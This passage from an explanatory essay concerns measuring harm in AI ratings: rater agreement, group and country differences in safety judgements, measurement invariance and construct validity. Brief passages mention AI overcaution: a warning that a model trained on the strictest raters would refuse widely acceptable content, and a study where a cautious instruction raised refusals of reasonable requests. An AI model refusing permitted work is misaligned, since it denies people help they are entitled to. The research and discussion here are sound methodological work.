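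Comparisons can rank two chatbots by harmfulness, but they don't show whether both are very safe or both are dangerous. To add a threshold, a team can include a reference answer it considers only just acceptable and ask raters whether each new answer is worse. The team still has to decide where to set that threshold. With 100 answers, there are also 4,950 possible pairs, so most projects can collect judgments on only a fraction of them.

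### What agreement costs

Röttger and colleagues' guidelines raised agreement from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.78 by having 20 people apply one view of hate speech. There is no reason to think they came to share that view.

This is fine for many purposes. A company has to decide, for example, whether its chatbot may tell people to eat rice that has been on the counter overnight. Without guidelines, whichever raters see the answer make that decision, and the next group may decide differently. Guidelines also put the choice in writing, so users, critics and colleagues can read it and object. The team can then correct errors by checking ratings against the text.

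The main argument against guidelines is that they can hide how much people disagree. Someone who sees only the kappa of 0.78 could conclude that people largely agree about hate speech, when raters who gave their personal views of the same posts had a kappa of 0.20. Nobody can recover those views from ratings made under guidelines. Röttger and colleagues also warn that choosing a single view may disregard people outside the majority, particularly if they have no part in writing the guidelines. If the ratings then shape a model or the instructions for a judge model, a few people's choice can affect a very large number of answers.

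A written definition can hide disagreement among raters. This does the most harm when a team wants to know what its users think, and much less when the team has to enforce some rule anyway. The definition can still be bad, and high agreement may make that harder to notice, since no rater's dissent will draw attention to it.

A team can limit the damage by keeping the ratings from the group that had no definition and publishing them beside the ratings the guidelines call for. But ten raters are too few to measure public opinion. If four of ten call the rice answer harmful, the share in the population they came from could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Röttger and colleagues mention a study in which 641 people rated toxicity, but for only 15 posts. Most teams couldn't afford that many raters for every item, but they could for the few rules that people are most likely to dispute.

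## Whether agreement holds across groups and countries

Raters who all grew up in homes where a pot of rice stays on the stove until the next day might agree almost perfectly that an answer about leftover rice is harmless. Their agreement may come from how their families cooked. Ten food-safety inspectors might agree just as closely that the same answer is harmful. Agreement within either group alone would suggest that "harmful" needs no definition, even though the two groups disagree.

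Many studies can't show whether agreement holds across groups, because they measure it only among similar people. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of how safely models behave in different countries, had two native speakers per country check each item. On yes-or-no questions, they agreed on an average of 92.7% to 98.1% of items, depending on the question. On a five-point scale of cultural sensitivity, their weighted kappa was 0.50. Both raters of an item came from the same country, so these figures don't show whether people in different countries mean the same thing by "sensitive".

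### Agreement within and between groups

*Within-group agreement* is agreement between raters who belong to the same group, such as women or residents of India. *Cross-group agreement* is agreement between members of a group and people outside it. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, combine the two in the *group association index*:

GAI = within-group agreement / cross-group agreement

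Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement within a group, and a similar coefficient, which pairs each member with outsiders, measures agreement across groups. An index compares the two. An index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other. A higher index means that the group has, to some extent, a view of its own. An index below 1 means that members agree with outsiders more than with each other, perhaps because the group combines people with quite different views.

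Two equally large groups might rate the same answers for harm and say "harmful" equally often, with agreement of 0.60 within each group and 0.30 between them. The index is then 0.60 / 0.30 = 2. About half of all pairs of raters come from the same group, so a team that ignores the groups would find a pooled agreement of about 0.45. It would find the same figure in a pool without groups where any two people agreed at 0.45. The team might then blame vague wording or careless work, when the disagreement is mostly between two groups of fairly consistent people.

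The index can also mislead because it doesn't show how high the agreement is. Agreement of 0.06 within a group and 0.03 outside it also gives an index of 2. In ratings of offensive comments that Prabhakaran and colleagues analysed, raters over 50 from a region that includes China had an index of 2.2, but their agreement was only 0.14 within the group and 0.06 with everyone else. These raters hardly agreed even with each other, so a team should report both agreement figures beside the index.

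Small groups can get extreme values by luck. To check for this, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the group labels among the raters, without changing anyone's ratings, and recalculate. If very few of thousands of shuffles produce a value as extreme as the real one, luck is an unlikely explanation. Testing dozens of groups will still produce some false alarms, so the researchers also report which results survive a correction for the number of tests.

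They tried the method on DICES, a 2023 dataset in which 104 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. No age group or gender stood out. Among combinations of ethnicity and gender, only White men had an index that was still significant after the correction, at 1.26. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for the whole pool. Asian women had the lowest index, 0.54. The pool included only nine White men and nine Asian women, too few to show how either group judges safety across the country.

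### Six hundred people and a thousand images

DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for AI-generated images, has larger groups of raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The raters judged 1,000 images, each shown with the prompt that produced it, and each image received about 32 ratings. Overall reliability was 0.24. The researchers had favoured images that trained safety raters disagreed on, so agreement on ordinary images would probably be higher.

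A companion analysis, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), gives the agreement within and between groups. Here are the five ethnic groups and some of their subgroups by age:

| Group | Within-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |
| White | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
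| South Asian | 0.258 | 0.248 | 1.04 |
| Latino | 0.245 | 0.247 | 0.99 |
| East Asian | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.98 |
| Black, Generation Z | 0.326 | 0.235 | 1.38 |
| Black, millennial | 0.307 | 0.237 | 1.29 |
| Black, Generation X | 0.241 | 0.226 | 1.06 |
| East Asian, Generation X | 0.189 | 0.227 | 0.83 |

Sorting raters by age, gender or ethnicity alone removed very little of the disagreement, since average agreement within these broad groups was 0.25, almost the same as in the whole pool. Black raters were the only broad group whose index remained significant after the correction. They agreed with each other about as much as members of other ethnic groups did, but less with raters outside their group.

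The two younger groups of Black raters had the highest indices of any combination of age and ethnicity, and theirs were the only ones that remained significant after the correction. Agreement within these groups was also higher than usual, but 0.33 is still low. A team that hired one young Black rater to represent the rest would get a poor estimate of what the others thought.

A difference this small can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues simulated an ordinary evaluation 100 times, each time drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everybody else. They counted the images that usually came out unsafe for the group and safe for the others. Of the 450 images chosen for possible bias, they found 24 to 28 such images for South Asian, Latino and Black raters, or roughly 6%. An evaluation with few raters from these groups could pass those images without anyone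 noticing the disagreement.

### Harmful to you, or to others

DIVE's raters answered two questions about each image: how harmful they found it, and how harmful other people would find it. The scale ran from 0 to 4. Every group gave higher scores for other people, and the groups moved closer together when they did:

| Average score | Men | Women | White raters | Black raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
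| Harmful to you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The gap between women and men fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and between Black and White raters from 0.43 to 0.20. Perhaps all groups imagine much the same public when they think about "others".

*Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a study of the comments that DIVE's raters left, reports average agreement scores of 0.658 for harm to others and 0.568 for harm to oneself, although its text describes the comparison the other way round. The study also tested whether women gave higher scores because so many of the images sexualised women. Leaving out 350 sexual and gender-related images hardly changed the difference between women and men, so those images are not the main reason.

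Raters agreed more when predicting other people's reactions, but that does not make their predictions a better measure of harm. The experiment on finches and whales showed that people are bad at judging how many others share their view. The predictions might be useful to a company worried about complaints, but a company that wants to know who is upset should ask the people concerned about their own reactions.

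Raters who are asked only "Is this harmful?" must each decide whose harm to count. Some of the resulting disagreement has nothing to do with values, and a definition that specifies whose harm counts can remove it.

### Comparing countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) drew its 4,309 raters from 21 countries in eight regions, while DIVE's raters lived in the United States and Britain. The D3CODE raters judged how offensive 4,554 social media comments were, with at least three people from every region rating each comment. The researchers chose many of the comments because earlier raters had disagreed about them or because they mentioned a religion, gender or sexual orientation.

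Agreement within regions was very low, between 0.09 and 0.14. The index, which compares agreement within a region to agreement with other regions, was highest for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22), and all three results remained significant after the correction. It was 1.00 for the region that includes China, so people there agreed with people in other regions as much as with each other. Regions differed, but these differences were much smaller than the disagreement within each region.

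Half of the raters saw a definition of "extremely offensive" language, which mentioned profanity, rudeness and words meant to insult. The other half used their own idea of offensiveness. Comparing the two halves could show whether a definition increases agreement between countries, but the paper's main analyses do not make this comparison.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for every safety dataset that recorded both where raters came from and demographic details such as age and gender. Only eight of the 1,062 candidates they found qualified. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression.

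One study added effects for demographics and cultural zone to the usual split of a rating into item and rater effects. If cultural zone matters, adding it should explain some of the variation in raters' strictness that demographics don't.

| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Items | Countries | Variation between raters that zones explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | Offensive comments | 4,300 | 4,600 | 21 | 4.8% |
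| DICES-990 | Chatbot conversations | 119 | 990 | US and India | 6.5% |
| CREHate | Hate speech in English | 1,000 | 1,600 | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, US | 1.1% |
| Severity | Kinds of harmful content | 1,400 | 66 | 8 | 3.2% |
| PRISM | Their own chatbot conversations | 1,300 | 7,500 | More than 10 | 1.1% |
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in images | 379 | 3,500 | More than 10 | 18.5% |
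| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 299 | More than 10 | 2.1%, not significant |
| DIVE | AI-generated images | 636 | 1,000 | Residents of Britain and the US, born in more than 10 countries | None |

Zones improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets. In DIVE they predicted ratings on their own but added nothing once the model included demographics, probably because ethnicity and country of birth overlap so much.

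The effects are mostly small. They average 4.6%, or 2.7% without CulturalFrames, which has the largest effect. Raters in each country judged a different set of CulturalFrames images, so the images may account for some of that effect. PRISM has a similar weakness because each person rated only their own conversation. No two people from different countries judged the same output, so their agreement can't be calculated.

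Zones can differ little in average strictness and still disagree strongly about particular items, because one zone could be stricter about religion and more lenient about sex. Saakyan and colleagues therefore divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably call unsafe. In most datasets, about 10% of items qualified. One was a comment that called the Roman Catholic Church's conduct disgusting. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries marked it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

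Some of that 10% must be noise. Suppose that one person in five in every quadrant would call a certain item unsafe. With three raters per quadrant, the study's minimum, the item would be marked as culturally sensitive by chance about 7% of the time. Most items had more raters. The study's criterion was lenient, requiring only that the pattern be more likely than not, and when the researchers required a probability above 0.7, the share fell to about 3%. To find out how much of the remainder is real, one could divide the same raters into four random groups and count again.

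Saakyan and colleagues also warn against always siding with the quadrant whose raters choose "unsafe". A model trained that way would refuse much that most people everywhere find acceptable.

### Which judgements travel

To compare how well judgements of fact, style and morality hold up across countries, researchers would need people in several countries to rate the same outputs for, say, factual errors, wordiness and harm. None of the datasets above does this. Nearly all of them concern safety or offence, so they can't show whether people in different countries agree less about harm than about other properties.

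In D3CODE, regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people, and least about comments chosen for their moral language. This suggests that agreement between countries on a single property, such as harm, can depend on the subject of the comment.

The Severity ratings suggest that agreement on clear cases holds across countries. Raters in eight countries judged 66 kinds of harmful content, and all 66 counted as unsafe under the cutoff that Saakyan and colleagues used elsewhere. The researchers had to raise the cutoff to find any differences, and then only two of the 66 divided the quadrants in the way they were looking for. The raters seem to have agreed that the content was harmful and to have differed over how harmful it was.

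A stated rule may also work reasonably well across languages. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark with 13 language settings, ten raters per item decided whether a question or response broke a specific rule. Their verdicts matched the benchmark's labels 88.1% of the time for simple questions and 72.6% for responses written to be borderline. The study had no comparison group without the rule, and a language model had produced the labels, so the result shows only that people in many languages could apply the rules roughly as the model had.

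Agreement on style in one language may not carry over to another, so a team that has found fluency easy to rate in English should not assume the same in Estonian. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026), Estonian raters found AI-written dialogues logical but unnatural, with phrases that seemed to come from English. Kappa was only 0.32 for fluency, which was among the easier properties to rate in the Hindi texts. When judge models scored similar dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, their scores for coherence and fluency varied considerably between languages.

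Raters in different countries should agree on word count if they share a language, and on factual accuracy if they have a verified answer. They will probably agree less on wordiness and politeness, which depend on local manners. These are guesses, and a team that works in two countries can test them on its own outputs with a small pilot.

### Translation, concept or threshold

If 60% of raters in one country call the rice answer harmful and 30% do in another, the gap has at least three possible explanations, and each requires a different remedy.

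The translation may be at fault. The second country's word for "harmful" may be closer to "poisonous", or the translator may have turned "usually fine" into "not recommended". If so, the team needs a better translation before it can learn what people in either country think.

Raters may also have *different concepts*. In one country, "harmful" may cover only injury and illness, while in the other it also covers encouraging waste or disrespecting elders. The team can choose one of these meanings and define the word that way, or report results for each country separately.

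Raters in two countries may disagree because they have the same concept of harmfulness but a *different threshold*. The team can then rank answers by harmfulness in a way that both countries would accept, but it has to decide whose cutoff to use.

Disagreement caused by missing context can also look like a national difference. Advice to drink the tap water is harmless in some places and dangerous in others, so raters who each imagine a reader in their own country may give different verdicts that are both correct.

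Raters in different countries can call a comment offensive at similar rates without sharing a concept of offensiveness. One comment in D3CODE grouped abortion, same-sex marriage and theft together as "adultery" and asked whether public support for them changed God's law. Most raters in the Arab countries and most in North America called it offensive. Some may have objected to the mention of same-sex marriage, and others, for nearly the opposite reason, to its being listed next to theft.

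Psychologists and survey researchers test for such problems by checking *measurement invariance*. A measure is invariant if the same level of the property leads to the same ratings whichever group the raters belong to. To test this, a team needs several questions about each answer, such as whether it could make a reader ill, whether the rater would warn a friend about it, and whether a company should block it. For each question and country, the usual model is

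rating = τ + λ × level + error

Here, "level" is how harmful the answer is, λ is how strongly ratings rise with harm, and τ is the rating that people give when the level is zero. The test adds requirements one at a time:

1. The same questions go together in both countries. If warning a friend is unrelated to the other two questions in one country, people there probably have a different concept.
2. λ is the same in both countries. If it isn't, the question is a stronger sign of harm in one country than in the other.
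3. τ is the same in both countries. If only this requirement fails, people share the concept but use the scale differently, and the team should not compare the countries' average scores.

At each step, the team fits the model with and without the requirement and checks whether imposing it makes the fit clearly worse.

If raters in one country score every question higher by a similar amount, the team cannot tell from the model whether those raters call answers dangerous more readily or the answers are more dangerous in that country. To help separate the two, the team can include a few answers that are equally risky everywhere, such as advice to drink bleach or to eat slightly stale bread, and compare how raters in each country score them.

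A team that asks raters only one question about each answer can do a simpler check by subtracting each country's average score from its ratings, as it would for individual raters who differ in strictness. If large gaps between countries remain on one kind of answer, such as religious jokes, raters are probably applying different concepts or working from a bad translation.

Neither check identifies a translation problem by itself. A direct test is to have bilingual people in one country rate both versions, half starting with each language. If their verdicts change with the language, the wording is causing the difference. *JuICE* (2026), which tests whether judge models notice cultural errors, uses a related design. It covers the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, each in its main language and in English, which allows comparisons between languages within a country. But models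 wrote separate responses for each combination of country and language, and isolating the effect of translation would require translating a single response.

Using English everywhere avoids translation but creates other problems. D3CODE's raters all reported good English and could mark comments they did not understand. Raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. Americans seem unlikely to have had more trouble than others with American comments, so perhaps people elsewhere were less willing to admit confusion. If so, some of their ratings were guesses.

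Studies of AI systems in several languages often mix all of these causes with changes in the system's own behaviour. In *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), ten models answered the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages, and a judge model, GPT-4o, labelled every answer as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. Only 12.8% of prompts got the same label in all 12 languages. This is a strict standard, because even if each language independently received a prompt's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time. The models also wrote a new answer in each language, so a change of label may reflect a different answer. The figure is therefore weak evidence of whether Tamil and Punjabi speakers would disagree about the same answer.

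### Recruiting by group or by outlook

If most disagreement lies within groups, recruiting raters by age, ethnicity or country may not make sense. Salminen and colleagues' 2018 study of hateful comments, which Davani and colleagues cite, states its finding in its title: "Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual".

Later work mostly reports similar results. Xu and Jurgens describe research in which raters had stable individual biases and their psychological and moral traits were linked to the labels they chose. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) fitted a statistical model to a labelling task and found that differences between raters, and between their readings of particular items, mattered more than how hard the items were. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about American elections, found links between demographics and labels, but they were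 generally small. People further to the right were more likely to call a post hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14, which corresponds to only 2% of the variation.

Davani and colleagues asked their raters 36 questions about moral values and sorted the raters into six clusters with similar answers. Overall, these clusters had less distinct views than the regions did, although one had an index of 1.46, higher than any region's. Four of the others were close to 1 and one was 0.75, so people who gave similar answers about morality often agreed no better about offensive comments.

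Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual habits and values can predict ratings better than demographics, but defend demographic sampling as practical. A recruitment platform can select people by country and age before they start. It can't select people who are strict about blasphemy unless somebody has already tested them. Testing costs money, and the team may have to pay people it then turns away.

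The two sides are partly answering different questions. Demographics are a poor substitute for a rater's earlier labels when predicting how that rater will label the next item. But recruiting widely is a good way to find out what a pool might overlook, even if group differences are small on average. The two dozen biased images in DIVE, for example, would have only a minor statistical effect but would still embarrass the company that released them.

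Judge models do not yet reliably predict how different groups of raters will judge. Saakyan and colleagues trained or prompted four models to predict each quadrant's verdicts, and on D3CODE the models did not consistently beat a program that always answers "unsafe". On a set in which half the comments were culturally sensitive, a trained model identified the sensitive ones with an F1 score of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.67 that flagging every comment would have scored. In *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026), models told to answer as professionals from a particular country failed to reproduce differences between the real professionals.

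Those professionals disagreed about whether a chatbot should give the same medical answer in every language or adapt it. Among the medical respondents, 57% in the United States preferred adaptation, compared with 47% in Spain and 35% in Germany. An international rating project that uses one definition of a good answer for all three countries therefore takes a side in this disagreement.

For most projects, a reasonable compromise is to recruit raters from the countries where people will use the system and have them all rate the same 20 or 30 items before the main task. The team can then calculate agreement within and between countries for each property, and identify unusually strict raters in any country. If agreement between countries is much lower for "harmful" than for "false", people from each country should help write the definition of "harmful", and the team should test it in every country.

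## Whether raters who agree are measuring the right thing

Suppose raters in every country think the last line of the rice answer, which says to throw the rice away if it smells off, is a proper safety warning, so they mark the answer as harmless. They would agree within and between groups, even after any correction for chance. But the scores the team reports as harmlessness would measure whether an answer sounds careful.

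A *construct* is an abstract quality, such as harmfulness or helpfulness, that people can't observe directly and instead infer from indicators. *Construct validity* is the degree to which ratings measure the construct the team says they measure. Psychologists developed much of the theory because they had the same problem measuring qualities such as anxiety.

### Checking a measure when there is no yardstick

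Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, asked how to check a test of a quality that has no fully adequate measure. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. A tester who only wants to predict sweating needs only that correlation. But if the tester says the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations become relevant, such as that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news.

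The tester then has to collect evidence that can distinguish the two explanations. If high scorers also seem tense to people who know them and think less clearly when they receive painful electric shocks, the anxiety explanation becomes more plausible. If scores are unrelated to students' career aims, the ambition explanation becomes less plausible. Similarly, 90% agreement on "harmful" is a fact about the raters, and anyone who uses their ratings to measure how much harm a chatbot does needs further evidence that the ratings measure it.

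Cronbach and Meehl also warned against assuming that an expert's judgement is better than the test. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a blotter on the desk. Counting dots in a drawing test might be just as good a sign of rigidity. A panel of safety experts can also base its ratings on weak evidence of this kind.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas to computer systems that score people. They separate a construct from its *operationalisation*, the procedure that turns it into numbers, and argue that many harms come from a mismatch between the two. For example, COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones, so a program that predicts arrests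 well could still be bad at predicting crimes. In a rating project, the operationalisation is the guidelines, the raters and the rule for combining their answers.

### "Harmful" on four levels

Wallach and colleagues, whose work on demeaning text appeared at the start, divide measurement into four levels, which they adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Here is how a team might take "harmful" through them:

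| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by the word | Illness, injury, distress, insult, help with crime, ruinous financial advice |
| Systematized concept | The definition the team chooses, tied to things it can observe | Advice that puts a typical reader at serious risk of illness or injury, as shown by unsafe steps or missing warnings |
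| Instrument | Guidelines, raters, questions and scoring rule | Five raters answer a question about unsafe steps and one about warnings, and the majority decides |
| Measurements | The resulting ratings and totals | "12% of these answers are harmful" |

When a team goes straight from the background concept to the instrument without writing a definition, each rater has to narrow the concept down privately, and nobody records the result. Wallach and colleagues describe this problem in two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The tests' makers defined stereotypes only broadly, so crowdworkers had to decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

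If one rater thinks of illness and another of insult, the final figure of 12% mixes the two in a way nobody chose, but the team can at least notice the problem from the low agreement. If all the raters think only of physical injury, they may agree almost perfectly, and a team that also wanted to count distress would have no sign that anything was wrong.

Complaints are also harder to settle without a definition. Suppose a nurse says that 12% is too low. She may mean that the team should have counted distress, which is an objection to the concept, or that the raters overlooked missing warnings, which is an objection to the instrument. With a written definition, the team can tell which objection she is making. A nurse can also criticise a plain English sentence much more easily than a scoring program.

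### Four kinds of evidence

Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to examine validity. Four of them are especially useful for ratings.

*Content validity* is how well the definition and questions cover what belongs to the construct and leave out what does not. Wallach and colleagues learned from their work on demeaning text that a list of demeaning patterns could omit calling disabled people "inspirational". Raters using such a list could agree perfectly and still miss a remark that many disabled people find demeaning.

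*Convergent validity* is how closely ratings match another measure of the same construct. A team could compare its raters' verdicts on food advice with those of inspectors who check each answer against a safety manual.

To have *discriminant validity*, ratings must also differ from measures of other constructs. Demeaning text is often hostile, so raters asked to identify demeaning text might actually be marking hostility. A team could test this with outputs that are hostile but demean no social group, such as a rude reply to one user about a spelling mistake.

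*Predictive validity* is how well ratings predict outcomes outside the rating task that should follow from the construct. If raters can recognise harmful food advice, the answers they mark as harmful should lead to more complaints or illnesses than the answers they pass.

Agreement between raters is a poor substitute for evidence that they are measuring the right thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a continuum. Reliability is agreement between measurements made in very similar ways, and validity is agreement between measurements made in very different ones. Two raters who read the same guidelines and look at the same screen are measuring in almost the same way, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability.

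### Confident answers and missed errors

The rice example at the start of this section was invented, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found something similar in real ratings. They instructed language models to answer the same kinds of request in an assertive or a cautious tone. Online workers, who weren't told about these instructions, marked errors in the answers. For each type of error, the researchers also carefully checked 300 answers themselves.

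The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, so a team relying on the workers would have ranked the two styles in the wrong order. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers knew what they were testing and acknowledged that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. They also left out refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% under the cautious instruction. Still, agreement among the workers could not have exposed the problem, because people who all trust a confident tone tend to miss the same errors.

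In another experiment, one group of workers marked ten kinds of error in 900 answers, while a different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. The scorers may not have cared about these errors or may not have noticed them. Either way, training a model on overall scores rewards accuracy only weakly.

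The researchers also showed some answers under the wrong request. This should make an answer irrelevant but no less true. The workers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers. They seem to have decided that an answer was bad and then found fault with everything about it, which psychologists call a *halo effect*. Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to Edward Thorndike, who in 1920 thought a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high.

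The models in these experiments are long out of date, and later evidence on surface cues is mixed. In NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings from 2024, response length had a correlation of only 0.08 with helpfulness scores, so those raters were not simply rewarding long answers, but nobody on that project measured assertiveness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which judge models did favour longer responses and sometimes classed unsafe text as harmless after researchers added an apology.

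Raters can also agree about misleading material. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents deal with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and asked more questions, and agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Even if raters agreed on the score for every conversation, the scores could still poorly predict how the agents would treat real customers.

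### How low reliability hides validity

Agreement does not prove validity, but a lack of it makes validity hard to see. If the errors in two measures are random and independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Random errors spread out each set of scores without adding to what the two sets share, so they pull the correlation towards zero.

Suppose single ratings of harm have a reliability of 0.3, inspectors' scores for the same answers have a reliability of 0.8, and the true correlation between the ratings and the scores is 0.9. The team will observe a correlation of only 0.9 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.44. It might conclude that its raters are judging something other than harm, when it only needs more raters. With ten raters per answer, the reliability of the average rating rises to 0.81 and the expected correlation to about 0.72.

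The formula also shows when low reliability doesn't fully explain a weak correlation. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive with both classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The two measures of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The word test was unreliable (0.28 to 0.42), but correcting for the unreliability of both methods raises the correlations only to about 0.18 to 0.28.

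The classmates' ratings of different traits correlated with each other at 0.63 to 0.78, nearly as high as the reliability of the ratings (0.74 to 0.89). The ratings were consistent, but they probably did not reflect four separate traits.

### Are correctness and helpfulness separate?

In HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, scores for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.943, up from 0.853 in the older HelpSteer dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer responses were coherent, so accuracy became more important in deciding whether a response helped. This is plausible because a false answer to a factual question is seldom useful.

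Each rater gave both scores, so the overlapping definitions may instead have led raters to make one judgement and enter it twice.

Reliability offers a rough test of whether raters' errors on the two properties were independent. After filtering, agreement between two raters was about 0.79 for each property. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an average of three such ratings would have a reliability of about 0.92. With independent errors, the observed correlation between the properties should be no higher than about 0.92, even if the properties always went together. The actual correlation was slightly higher, which suggests that some errors carried over from one score to the other. For instance, a rater who misread a response would probably have marked it down on both properties.

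This is only a hint, because the excess is small and kappa is not exactly the reliability used in the formula. But the filtering had inflated kappa, so the real ceiling was probably lower than 0.92. Both explanations could be partly true.

To test whether raters distinguish correctness from helpfulness, a team could have one group rate correctness and another rate helpfulness. The test should include responses on which the two ratings ought to differ, such as a true statement that ignores the question or a useful travel plan with one wrong date. The team can then compare the correlation between two people's correctness ratings with the correlation between one person's correctness ratings and another's helpfulness ratings. If both correlations are equally high, the team is collecting the same information twice, and refining the two definitions separately is unlikely to help.

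### Properties with no neutral definition

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are *essentially contested*. People use these words to praise something with several parts, but disagree about which parts matter most. Each side can give good reasons, so the dispute may continue even when everybody is well informed.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that researchers who seem to disagree about which formula measures fairness often disagree about what fairness is. That is a dispute about values, and they want people to debate it openly rather than in mathematics that those affected can't easily follow.

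Some properties, such as hate speech, may have no neutral definition. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways to understand hate speech: as speech that promotes violence, or as speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A call to beat up bank managers fits only the first definition, while a calm essay arguing that a religious minority should lose the vote fits only the second. A team therefore has to decide what is wrong with hate speech before it can classify these texts.

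A third definition that avoids the choice is hard to find. A list of banned slurs would not flag the essay, even though it looks objective. A majority vote would still require deciding who should vote.

However, a concept is not contested just because measuring it requires choices. Jacobs and Wallach point out that even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to include shoes or hair, and whether standing height is relevant for someone who uses a wheelchair. The purpose of the measurement usually settles these choices. Someone designing a doorway should include shoes, and nobody will object that this gets the meaning of height wrong.

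The two definitions of hate speech also classify many texts the same way, including any call to massacre a minority. People on both sides can agree on narrower descriptions too, such as whether a text compares a group to rats, even when they disagree about whether it is hate speech. A team can therefore publish a separate count for each such description and let readers decide which ones matter. But if it adds up some of the counts and calls the total "hate speech", it takes a side.

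People who disagree about a concept today may still come to agree on it. Cronbach and Meehl describe how people first judged temperature by touch. The mercury thermometer roughly matched what they felt, but it also gave different observers the same reading and showed that samples of one material melted at nearly the same temperature. People came to trust the thermometer more than their hands, without first having to settle what "hot" meant. Harm in the sense of illness might become easier to measure in a similar way, because there are facts about who falls ill. This is less likely for fairness, since better data would not settle which of two fair-sounding principles should come first.

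### When disagreement is the measurement

For some properties, trying to make raters agree is a mistake. If "offensive" means that a text offends people, and a joke offends 40 of 100 readers, then none of the readers is wrong and the right answer is 40%.

Agreement coefficients can be misleading when the goal is to measure how many people an output offends. Suppose each of 200 jokes offends 40% of the public. Alpha would be close to zero, because the jokes are equally offensive overall and readers disagree about all of them. A large survey could still accurately measure how many people each joke offends. The survey is reliable if another sample of readers would give similar percentages. With 100 readers per joke, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

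Chehbouni and colleagues raise a related objection to using judge models for subjective tasks such as labelling hate speech. Judge models tend to agree with each other more than people do, so replacing people with models can hide the variety of human opinion.

Measures of people's reactions still need to be validated. The raters may differ from the people who will read the outputs, report what they think would offend others, or have no real reaction.

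One way to tell whether a property consists in people's reactions is to ask whether everybody could be wrong about it. Everybody could believe the rice is safe, and the toxin in it would still make people sick. But if a story bores every reader, it makes little sense to say they are all mistaken about being bored.

"Offensive" can mean that a remark offends people or that it should. Someone who calls a remark offensive when nobody present took offence means the second, and raters need a standard to judge that because a survey of people's reactions can't settle it. "Harmful" also covers two kinds of property, since distress depends on how a person reacts and food poisoning does not. A team that puts both kinds of harm under one heading will want disagreement on some items and regard it as error on others, so it should ask about each kind separately.

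The same distinction applies to "good". Overall preference scores may validly measure what pleases raters, but Hosking and colleagues note that a pleasing response is not necessarily useful.

### How often AI tests define their target

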